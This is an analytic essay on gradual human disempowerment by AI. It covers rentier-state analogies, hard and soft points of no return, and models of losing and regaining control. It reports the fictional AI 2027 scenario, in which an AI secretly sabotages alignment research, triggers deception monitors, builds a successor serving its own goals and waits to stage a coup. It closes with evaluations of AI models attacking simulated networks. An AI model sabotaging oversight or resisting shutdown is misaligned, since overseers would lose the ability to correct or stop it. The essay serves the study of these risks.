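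### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that humanity could permanently lose control without a seizure of power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, choosing what to buy and going to court, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without human labour and thought. A government that let its population starve would soon have no taxpayers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that did nearly all human work more cheaply would remove that influence and weaken people's deliberate steering too.

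Firms pay people because they need their work, and make things people want because wages give people money to spend. Once AI costs less than a worker, a firm that keeps its staff may lose business to one that does not, so even reluctant employers come under pressure to replace people. Managers face the same pressure to hand over decisions, because someone who insists on understanding every investment will be slower than a rival who lets an AI choose. As wages fall, firms have less reason to produce for ordinary households and more reason to produce for governments, owners of capital and other automated firms. Total output could still grow quickly, but much of it might be data centres and power stations, which compete with households for land and energy.

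Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. This has limited how harmful a successful idea could be, since a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write songs, news and political arguments could keep such an idea in circulation whatever happened to its followers. AI systems could also compete with people for attention. An AI companion is available at any hour and never has problems of its own to discuss, so some users may come to prefer it to their friends.

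*Memetic Capture* (2026), a follow-up to this work, argues that the decline begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they bring to markets and elections. It cites social media as proof that algorithms can radicalise politics and change election results, but the evidence is weaker than that. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised they were. However, three months is a short time, and a news feed is much less persuasive than an AI companion that can hold a conversation.

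The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks, and AI could replace them in all of these roles. Kulveit and colleagues suppose only that governments would have less and less reason to consult their citizens, not that they would become hostile to them. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the legislators who voted on them and decided individual cases. If citizens revolted, automated security forces could contain them.

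The effect on taxation is easy to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is about 46% of output. If capital receives 90%, the maximum is below 10%. The state could replace the lost revenue by taxing AI, but its budget would then no longer depend on whether its citizens had work.

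Each of these losses makes the others worse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules, which speed up automation. A public that gets its news and companionship from AI may see little wrong with the result. People who worry about lost wages often propose that the state tax the profits and share them out, which assumes the state still listens to its citizens. If it stops listening, voters are supposed to correct it, which assumes the culture keeps them informed and able to organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system can correct the others only while it still works reasonably well itself. A government strong enough to control the largest AI companies would also have gained a great deal of power over everyone else.

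Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's influence shrinks compared with that of AI systems, though their living standards may rise. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs such as food and housing, perhaps because automated industries outbid them for land and energy.

Relative disempowerment is much easier to imagine, but a smaller share of power is not always a disaster. Almost everyone owns a negligible share of the world's wealth, yet many people still run their own lives and help choose their governments. A falling share of income is therefore not enough to show permanent disempowerment.

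### States that live on oil

Some governments already have little need for their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rent, which is income from owning something valuable, such as an oil field. A national oil company can earn most of a government's revenue with a small workforce, many of them foreigners. The government then need not tax salaries or bargain with the people who earn them. Medieval English kings called parliaments largely because they needed money for wars, but a ruler with enough oil can pay for a war, a police force and generous subsidies without asking anyone. Under Kulveit and colleagues' argument, AI would give governments a similar source of income and could also replace the police.

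Oil states vary too much to show whether governments neglect people they do not need. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela has suffered mass poverty in recent years, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have free schooling and health care and most are far from destitute. Norway is richer still, taxes its people heavily and is one of the world's most stable democracies. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

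But a government can treat people well without giving them any power. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and long had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but the subsidies continued. Such citizens live comfortably at their ruler's discretion, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

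Norway already had strong parties, courts and a professional civil service when companies found its first big oil field in 1969, which suggests that the order of events matters. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to act before the money arrives. They propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. At a rate of 10%, the government of the country where a customer lives would collect ten cents on each dollar the customer spends on AI, wherever the company keeps its computers. The tax could pay for public services, but it would not restore workers' former bargaining power, because a state that lives on AI revenue is in much the same position as one that lives on oil. The government would still have some interest in its citizens' prosperity, because the tax raises nothing from people with no money to spend.

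Oil states also raise a problem for the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Several Gulf monarchies could not function without their millions of migrant workers, who have almost no political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies have a great deal of political influence, although they do little paid work. Besides economic usefulness, votes, laws, organisation and family loyalty evidently matter, and AI would not remove all of them at once. But even the richest oil rulers have needed soldiers, officials and foreign customers, so oil states may understate what would happen if a government needed nobody.

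### Small failures that add up

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions keep functioning but stop working for people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual route that ends in breakdown. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, "decisive". In an "accumulative" scenario, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

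| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing limited harm |
| Spread | Rapidly into almost every important system | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Course | Sudden, with little to slow it down | Partial recoveries, each leaving society weaker |
| Oversight she recommends | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Many regulators who share warnings |

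Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to other systems that use its output. Those systems may amplify it, as when automated traders react to one another's sales. Past a certain threshold, another small disturbance can change how the whole network behaves. How close a society is to that threshold depends on its resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover. In a blackout, for example, people rely on savings, neighbours, hospitals and official announcements they trust. The same blackout will do more damage if unemployment has used up the savings and years of faked videos have destroyed trust in announcements.

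Her main example, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and false stories already in circulation turn people against each other. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

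The scenario shows how separate harms might combine, but gives no way to judge how likely that is. Its weakest part is the claim that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. Yet world output was above its 2019 level by the end of 2021, partly because vaccines and money also crossed borders quickly. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks now travel fast, but it is evidence against the claim that societies cannot recover from them.

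Her argument also depends on resilience declining over time, but disruptions sometimes increase it. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators made banks hold more capital against losses. In a paper on both gradual accounts, Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. A convincing accumulative scenario would have to explain why people stopped making such repairs, or why AI caused damage faster than they could repair it.

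### Whether people could still change course

A loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as a separate condition, and distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are never to regain it. For example, Poles had very little influence over their government in 1942 and 1982, but neither loss was permanent.

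The argument that the loss of control could be permanent is that AI weakens the tools people would use to recover their influence. A strike depends on the employer needing the strikers, a boycott on the company needing the boycotters' money, and an election on officials carrying out the result. Even a public inquiry needs people who understand the subject well enough to tell when a witness is misleading them. In the past, people who lacked some of these tools could use another to obtain them, as British workers did. Irwin and colleagues describe Engels' pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when real wages stagnated while output per worker rose. Few workers could vote, and Parliament had banned trade unions for much of that time. But factories needed their labour, and over the following century workers won legal unions, the vote and much higher pay. If AI did the work, their descendants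 could not win such gains in the same way.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who regretted this would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing it. Dependence alone might make the change irreversible, because people could rely on the systems too heavily to switch them off even if the off switch still worked.

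In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to model how institutions lose the ability to recover. In the model, governments concentrate on visible crises and move their experts away from slower problems. Each move leaves less expertise for questioning AI recommendations, so governments delegate more to AI systems. Below a certain threshold, rebuilding the expertise would take more resources than any institution was willing to commit. Governments in the simulation reach this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they have safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. But the threshold and the rates of decline are assumptions. The model shows that permanent loss would follow if real institutions behaved this way, but provides no evidence that they do.

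The tools might also weaken at different speeds. Wages could fall within a few years of cheap and capable AI, but people would keep the right to vote until somebody abolished it. From the 1870s, cheap imported grain cut the British aristocracy's income from land, but aristocrats in the House of Lords could still block almost any law until 1911. If voters similarly kept their rights for a generation after losing their wages, they would have time to tax AI companies or require human control of important systems.

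Nobody overthrew the aristocrats, and many of them stayed rich, but they never regained their veto. This is a fairly good example of a group losing power permanently and mostly peacefully. However, their power passed to a far larger group of people, which most historians count as progress. The comparison shows that a group can lose power gradually and permanently, but not that humanity as a whole could.

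The argument that disempowerment would be permanent is also stronger if it happens quickly, because people have to notice the problem while they can still fix it. Several generations of voters would have that chance if the decline took fifty years, but if Christiano is right that the decisive stage could last about a year, there might be only one election in that time, or none.

### Owners, advisers and protesters

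The most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, first argues that even if AI abolishes wages, somebody will own the AI. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they are paid, competition between systems that anyone can copy cheaply could push their pay down to their running costs, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50%. People would also still be the customers for AI-made culture and could refuse to buy what harmed them. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power.

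The critique then argues that those few would be unlikely to lose control, because a handful of leaders in the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would have strong reasons to keep it and few enough rivals to make agreements possible. Its author guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But a world in which a few hundred people permanently controlled everything could still be an existential catastrophe.

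Defenders of the gradual argument answer that owning something is different from controlling it. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do from day to day. If AI made every business decision, shareholders might do little more than receive dividends, and they would depend on an automated state to enforce their right to them. The critique is right that competition does not force anyone to let AI systems own property, since an AI can make money for its owner without keeping any. But voters might come to sympathise with AI systems and give them that right anyway, and AI wealth could then outgrow human wealth.

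Owners and voters might do better if each had a truthful AI adviser that could explain what was happening and help them organise. This is probably the strongest reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because it would restore some of the understanding that people lose in their scenario. But even an entirely loyal adviser might not help. Its user might prefer not to hear bad news, or might care much more about this year than about the next fifty. Advisers to two rival governments might each warn, accurately, that slowing down alone would be dangerous. An adviser that strictly obeyed the law might refuse to help citizens challenge a government that had changed the law to protect itself. Rich people might also have better advisers than everyone else.

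People could start to lose influence while they still appeared to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of the economy could drift away from what people want.

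*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the strongest case it can for the view it criticizes. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers in several rival blocs. Many customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down distant problems, and they come to see nothing wrong with letting AI systems spend resources on their own projects. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer companies and control less of the economy each year. The critique describes this scenario as more convincing than expected. However, the scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time, enough that it doesn't help fix the problem but not so much that it sabotages the attempt. Like Shulman in 2019, the critique doubts that this would last, since millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed.

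Another argument in the same critique is that handing decisions to AI may not be bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. Delegation can indeed increase people's control, in the sense that they achieve their goals more reliably. A patient who chooses a good surgeon keeps control of her health, but she would lose it if she could never again change surgeons or refuse an operation. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a civilisation in that position.

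Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on sociology to argue that both gradual accounts wrongly treat people as passive. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects much larger conflicts, perhaps between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced. These could begin before AI is especially powerful, because fear of what is coming can change politics. A uniform worldwide decline is also unlikely, because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

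This makes the smooth version of gradual disempowerment hard to believe, but people can resist and still lose. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the looms stayed in use. The writers succeeded partly because the studios still needed their scripts, and more capable AI would remove that leverage. Jedlička accepts that people could lose control permanently, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Differences between countries help only if a country that kept people in charge could stay independent of those that did not. Christiano expected countries that kept people in charge to fall behind, but nobody knows how far.

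A group can gain from other people's consciences as well as from its own leverage. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 after two decades of campaigning, much of it by people who had nothing to gain. Enslaved people resisted, sometimes by armed revolt, but they had no vote in Parliament, and the economy's need for their labour had been a reason to keep them enslaved. They therefore depended heavily on allies who had power. If all of humanity lost its influence, its only possible allies would be AI systems.

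## The point of no return

If people can lose control gradually, their last chance to prevent a permanent loss may come well before the loss itself. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people should plan around this earlier date. He called it the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change the outcome, and thought it might come years before any AI held political power. He wrote partly for people choosing careers. Suppose someone expects an AI takeover in fifteen years and starts a six-year degree to help prevent it. If nobody can prevent it after year five, they will graduate too late to help, even though the takeover will still be nine years away.

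Toby Ord similarly suggests dating any existential risk by "the time when you can do something about it" rather than by the catastrophe. The effects of climate change lag far behind their causes, for example, so one generation could commit its descendants to a rise in sea level that it would not live to see. An asteroid also has to be deflected early, because a small push that could make it miss the Earth years in advance would be too weak a week before impact. Astronomers could calculate the deadline from the asteroid's path, but the deadline for AI depends on what companies, governments and AI systems do, which is much harder to predict.

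### How it could be too late before a takeover

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has built an AI agent more capable than any person and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. They will release a misaligned AI, which the cautious company could oppose only with a misaligned AI of its own. AI might still take years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop it.

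In another example, many limited AI systems, none of them superhuman, have become part of the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than anyone's ability to align them. So much money depends on AI that any proposal to slow it down, or to keep it out of positions of power, meets overwhelming political opposition. People worried about the risk wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

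In the last example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. The factions with the most money and data use it to win arguments, until public debate is so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously. The people who might have warned of the risk may also have lost their judgement.

The isolated AI is the most convincing of these examples because it combines an unsolved technical problem with a shortage of time. The other two depend on public opinion staying as it is, and a serious accident or mass unemployment might change it. Kokotajlo also defined the point of no return as the day when "we AI risk reducers" can no longer reduce the risk much, but the deadline that matters for existential risk is when people in general can no longer do so. A small group can lose its influence without humanity losing its own. Winston Churchill, for example, had little say in British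 policy for most of the 1930s, and Britain rearmed anyway.

### Hard and soft points

More recent discussions distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the hard point, AI can stop people from switching it off. At the soft point, people could still switch it off but are no longer willing to, because their economy, their armed forces or their personal relationships depend on it. Those who draw the distinction tend to think the soft point will come first and be about as difficult to reverse. Attachment as well as money can make an AI system difficult to withdraw, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew its GPT-4o model and then restored it after users complained.

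The two points call for different precautions, and a utility that guards fully against the hard point could still neglect the soft one. To guard against the hard point, a utility would keep the AI away from the computers and switches it would need to resist shutdown. It would also need enough trained staff and manual equipment to make shutting down the AI bearable, which is the precaution against the soft point.

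*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) tells a detailed story in which both points appear. By September 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has automated most of its AI research. Its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned and secretly does some of its safety research badly. Staff notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also keep flagging signs of deception, though they sometimes give false alarms. In October somebody leaks a memo about the suspected misalignment to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

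The story then splits. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and people remain in control. In the other, the committee does not slow down, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. By December, members of Congress and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. *AI 2027* describes that December as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years later.

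This last chance is a soft point of no return. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. They don't, because it is the best adviser they have ever had and nothing has gone wrong. The hard point comes by the end of 2029, when robots and factories fill special economic zones around the world and everyone knows that the AI could overpower humanity. Between these two points, people get cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, so most of them see less reason to resist each month.

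One changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie, but the margin is so narrow because the story has two endings, and it isn't evidence that a real decision would be as close. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending as a plan. They wrote that their forecasts for the years after 2026 were much less certain, and added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, with their median estimates somewhat later. A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), reopens the question of whether Agent-4 would let anyone shut it down. If it could have refused, the point of no return had already passed when the committee met, and the vote would have made no difference.

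### Whether there is a single date

One reader of *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return has no meaning unless we specify who might act and how. The reader gave the example of a falling ball, which gains about 10 metres per second of speed every second. A net that can hold a ball moving at 20 metres per second has to catch it within about two seconds, while a net that can hold one moving at 40 metres per second has about four. Similarly, a government that could find and close every large data centre would have a later deadline than one that could only fine the companies that own them. The objection is correct, and it implies that people can postpone the point of no return by preparing stronger measures.

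The same reader thought that people lose influence continuously, with no single point of no return. On that view, a pessimist should conclude that people have already lost most of it, including some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work for the alignment problem.

Kokotajlo agreed that the point depends on who is acting. He replied that he meant the loss of influence relative to what people have now, so past losses do not count, and the point comes when most of that influence is gone. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but so is the age at which a person becomes old, and people still need to plan for old age. His essay had also allowed for a gradual loss that might have begun years earlier. But he was evidently not satisfied with the idea, because in September 2022 he published a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR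 is his abbreviation for "point of no return").

Another objection to soft points is that political will comes and goes, so a lack of it today need not be final. In 2010 the German government extended the lives of its nuclear power stations, which supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it closed eight reactors within months, and the last three shut in 2023. A society can therefore decide to switch off something it depends on, although Germany had other sources of power and took twelve years to finish.

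Opinion about AI has also moved quickly. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) described the political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a site about law and security, that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had since signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. He found this very encouraging because the companies had basically planned to race until recently.

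The best reply is that a soft point of no return requires more than a temporary lack of will. It comes when nobody can still form an independent judgement and act on it, perhaps because officials, journalists and experts all get their advice from AI systems. This definition answers the objection but makes soft points rarer. A government that refuses to regulate AI because of lobbying has not passed one if an election or a disaster could change its mind. Its reluctance becomes permanent only if something else makes it so, such as the loss of every substitute for AI.

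People might also pass either point without noticing, and economic statistics would be a poor warning. In another essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo asks whether the AI capabilities that speed up world economic growth would come before or after those that cause a point of no return. Growth figures would look normal at the critical time if the capabilities that cause a point of no return came first, and very strong if both came together, as in *AI 2027*.

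Climbers near the summit of Everest have a similar problem, because they badly want to go on and cannot judge exactly when their remaining oxygen and daylight will no longer be enough. Expeditions therefore set a turnaround time in advance, often 2 p.m. In May 1996, several climbers kept going past it and a storm caught them on the way down; eight people died on the mountain. Governments could likewise agree on limits for AI before they know where the danger begins. For example, they could refuse to let AI run a power grid unless engineers had recently run that grid without it. Such limits would sometimes stop people who could safely have gone further, and anyone with a strong reason to continue could always ask for an exception.

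### A model of losing and regaining control

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, can make the idea more exact. None of the writers discussed here proposed this model.

At any time, people either have control of their critical systems or do not. While they have it, they lose it at a rate of *a* per year. While they do not, they regain it at a rate of *b* per year. If *p* is the probability that people are in control, it changes over time as follows:

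d*p*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *p*) − *ap*

The first term on the right represents people regaining control, and the second represents people losing it. In the long run the two balance, and the share of time that people spend in control settles at

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

The table shows what happens if people start in control and *a* is 1% per year.

| Rate of regaining control per year (*b*) | Average length of a loss | Chance of being in control after 100 years | Long-run share of time in control |
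|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 100 years | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 39% | 9% |
| 0 | For ever | 37% | 0% |

Recovering control matters as much as preventing its loss. People who lose control once a century and take ten years to regain it are in charge most of the time. If they can never regain it, making the loss a tenth as likely in any given year only postpones a permanent loss.

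In this model, the point of no return is where *b* reaches zero. That could happen while people were still in control, and nothing visible would change. The power would stay on and elections would go ahead, but the next loss of control would be permanent. People could still reduce *a* to help prevent that loss, even though they could no longer recover from it.

The last two rows are nearly the same after a century, at 39% and 37%, but in one recovery takes a thousand years and in the other it never comes. People living through that century could hardly tell from experience which world they were in, and the difference would matter far more to their descendants than to them.

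More elaborate models suggest how *b* could become very small. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how human skill declines when people rely on AI. Above a critical level of AI capability, skill collapses suddenly, and removing the AI does not restore it on any practical timescale because people with so little skill relearn too slowly. Three simpler models, in which skill declines smoothly, all predict an eventual recovery. The collapse therefore depends on the choice of equations, and even in the model that produces it, the recovery rate is slightly above zero.

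*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) is less pessimistic about skill itself. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people relearn something faster than they first learned it, and the paper predicts that this will hold for skills lost to AI. But an emergency may not leave enough time to relearn them. Engineers who needed six months to relearn manual operation would be little help in a blackout that became deadly within a week.

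The two-state model treats control as all or nothing, so it cannot describe a country that has lost control of its banks but not of its food supply. It also keeps *b* constant. *b* would probably fall during a long loss of control, as people who remembered how to run things died, though it could also rise if the AI in charge broke down. The model also does not specify who is in control, so a world run by one dictator would count as a success.

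The model also treats the two rates as separate, although *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that prevention and recovery may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. A utility that dismisses its manual crews, for example, weakens both. People can also change both rates. Chin and colleagues think a loss of control through AI may be recoverable, but only if every relevant level of society has systems that can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. Investing in such systems would raise *b* in the model.

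### Whether the danger will pass

If *b* is zero, the chance that people still have control is e^(−*A*), where *A* is the yearly risk added up over time. A constant risk of 1% adds up to 1 after a century, which gives a 37% chance. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, it never adds up to more than about 0.29, so there is a 75% chance that people keep control forever.

The middle row of the next table shows a risk that also starts at 1% but falls towards 0.1% instead of zero.

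| Yearly risk of permanent loss | Still in control after 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Falls from 1% towards 0.1% | 86% | 70% | 47% | 0% |
| Falls from 1% towards zero, halving every 20 years | 87% | 76% | 75% | 75% |

The two falling risks give similar results after a century, but only one leaves any long-term chance. A large reduction is therefore not enough if some risk remains for ever. For example, the world has cut its stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but a nuclear war is still possible.

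Ord believes that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, which he calls the precipice, and might be much safer afterwards. He told the Clearer Thinking podcast that humanity has existed for at least 200,000 years and could last for millions more, but that people have recently gained the power to destroy themselves. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) reports his estimate of about a one in six chance that humanity will not get through the next hundred years. This estimate covers every existential risk and corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.18%, far below the invented 1%. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier imagined civilisations on many planets discovering dangerous technologies. Some destroy themselves, while others learn to limit what they do and pass safely through what he called the "time of perils".

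Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for this. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a model of Ord's in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. Halving the risk for this century alone is worth half a century in either case, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next. Thorstad concludes that pessimists about existential risk undermine their own case for treating its reduction as astronomically important. Even if value grows steadily from century to century, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for one century is worth only half as much as the present century.

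Pessimists can avoid this conclusion if the risk will soon fall to a very low level. Suppose it is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that. Thorstad's formula then makes the future worth about 640 centuries instead of four, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries instead of 0.1. The argument depends on both how soon the risk falls and how far. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, the future would be worth about 110 centuries, and if it lasted two but the risk fell only to 2%, the future would be worth about 33.

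In some economic models, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the risk falls because a growing society spends more on safety. A reply in the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, suggests that Aschenbrenner's result depends mostly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. Thorstad finds the arguments for falling risk that do not involve AI too weak. The main alternative argument is that well-aligned superintelligent AI would protect people from nearly everything else, in which case the same technology would create the worst of the danger and then end it. An authority that could hold the risk near zero for thousands of years might also be much like Bostrom's singleton, and people would need to be very sure that they controlled it.

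Thorstad's figures do not apply directly to disempowerment, because he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing has value. A future in which humanity is disempowered but comfortable would presumably have some value.

The danger from AI may also be better described as a single step than as a yearly rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as one dangerous step that would be safer the more alignment research people had done beforehand. The paper's guess is that the risk starts at 50% and falls by about one percentage point for each year of research, so a ten-year delay would reduce it to 40%. *AI 2040* imagines governments postponing superintelligence by that long, from 2030 to 2040. The risk figures are one person's estimates, but if the danger does come from a single step, even a temporary delay could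 permanently improve humanity's chances, which it could not do under a constant yearly risk.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have long studied irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered projects that might do irreversible environmental damage. A government that floods a valley for a dam can never get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has a value of its own, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that Arrow and Fisher thought the idea might apply outside environmental economics, and that a later economist equated quasi-option value with the expected value of information.

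Suppose a country could scrap the manual controls of its power grid and rely entirely on AI. It would gain $100 million if the AI proved reliable and lose $300 million if it did not, and experts put the chance that it is reliable at 80%. Scrapping the controls now would therefore gain the country $20 million on average. If five years of experience would reveal whether the AI was reliable, the country could instead wait and scrap the controls only if it was. That would gain $80 million on average, minus the cost of waiting. Waiting is the better choice if it costs less than the $60 million difference, which is called the quasi-option value.

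*Metis AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and warns that standard expected-value calculations leave it out because they treat a decision as made only once. However, uncertainty can also favour acting on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, wait, or run a limited trial. In the model, greater uncertainty with the same average outcome can make both waiting and the trial more valuable, but does not change the value of full adoption. For a power grid, that favours letting AI run one region while engineers there keep practising manual operation.

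Some proposals would apply the same principle to AI development as a whole. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours stopping the development of the most advanced AI, compares four ways governments might respond, including an American race to control AI worldwide. MIRI concludes that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, countries build the means to monitor and restrict AI development, which MIRI calls an "off switch", and then probably use it. Governments that doubt the danger could still want the switch, since building it would not commit them to a halt. But the power to find and stop AI projects anywhere in the world would also be dangerous if misused, and whoever held it might be difficult to remove from power.

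Arrow and Fisher's reasoning works best for a decision-maker who can count on still having the choice later. A country that delays building superintelligent AI keeps its options open only if its rivals delay too, since one of them could otherwise make an irreversible decision for everyone. That is why *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown that each side can verify. Delay also hurts people whom AI might have helped in the meantime, such as patients waiting for a cure.

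Gradual disempowerment is another problem for this approach because it can happen without any decision that looks irreversible. A utility could lose its manual crews one at a time without anyone weighing the total loss, because each step on its own would be easy to undo. A regulator could catch the change by asking the utility every year how long it would take to switch to running the grid without AI, and then requiring it to try.

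## Tests of whether current AI could hold out against people

At the hard point of no return, AI could stop people from switching it off. No test measures how close that point is, but researchers can examine the abilities an AI would need to reach it. The AI would have to break into computer networks and find enough computing power to keep copies of itself running while people hunted for them, and it would need some inclination to do so. To hold out for years, it would also need people willing to maintain its machines, or robots to do that work. Current systems are much more capable with computer networks than with robots.

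### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs pumps and turbines.

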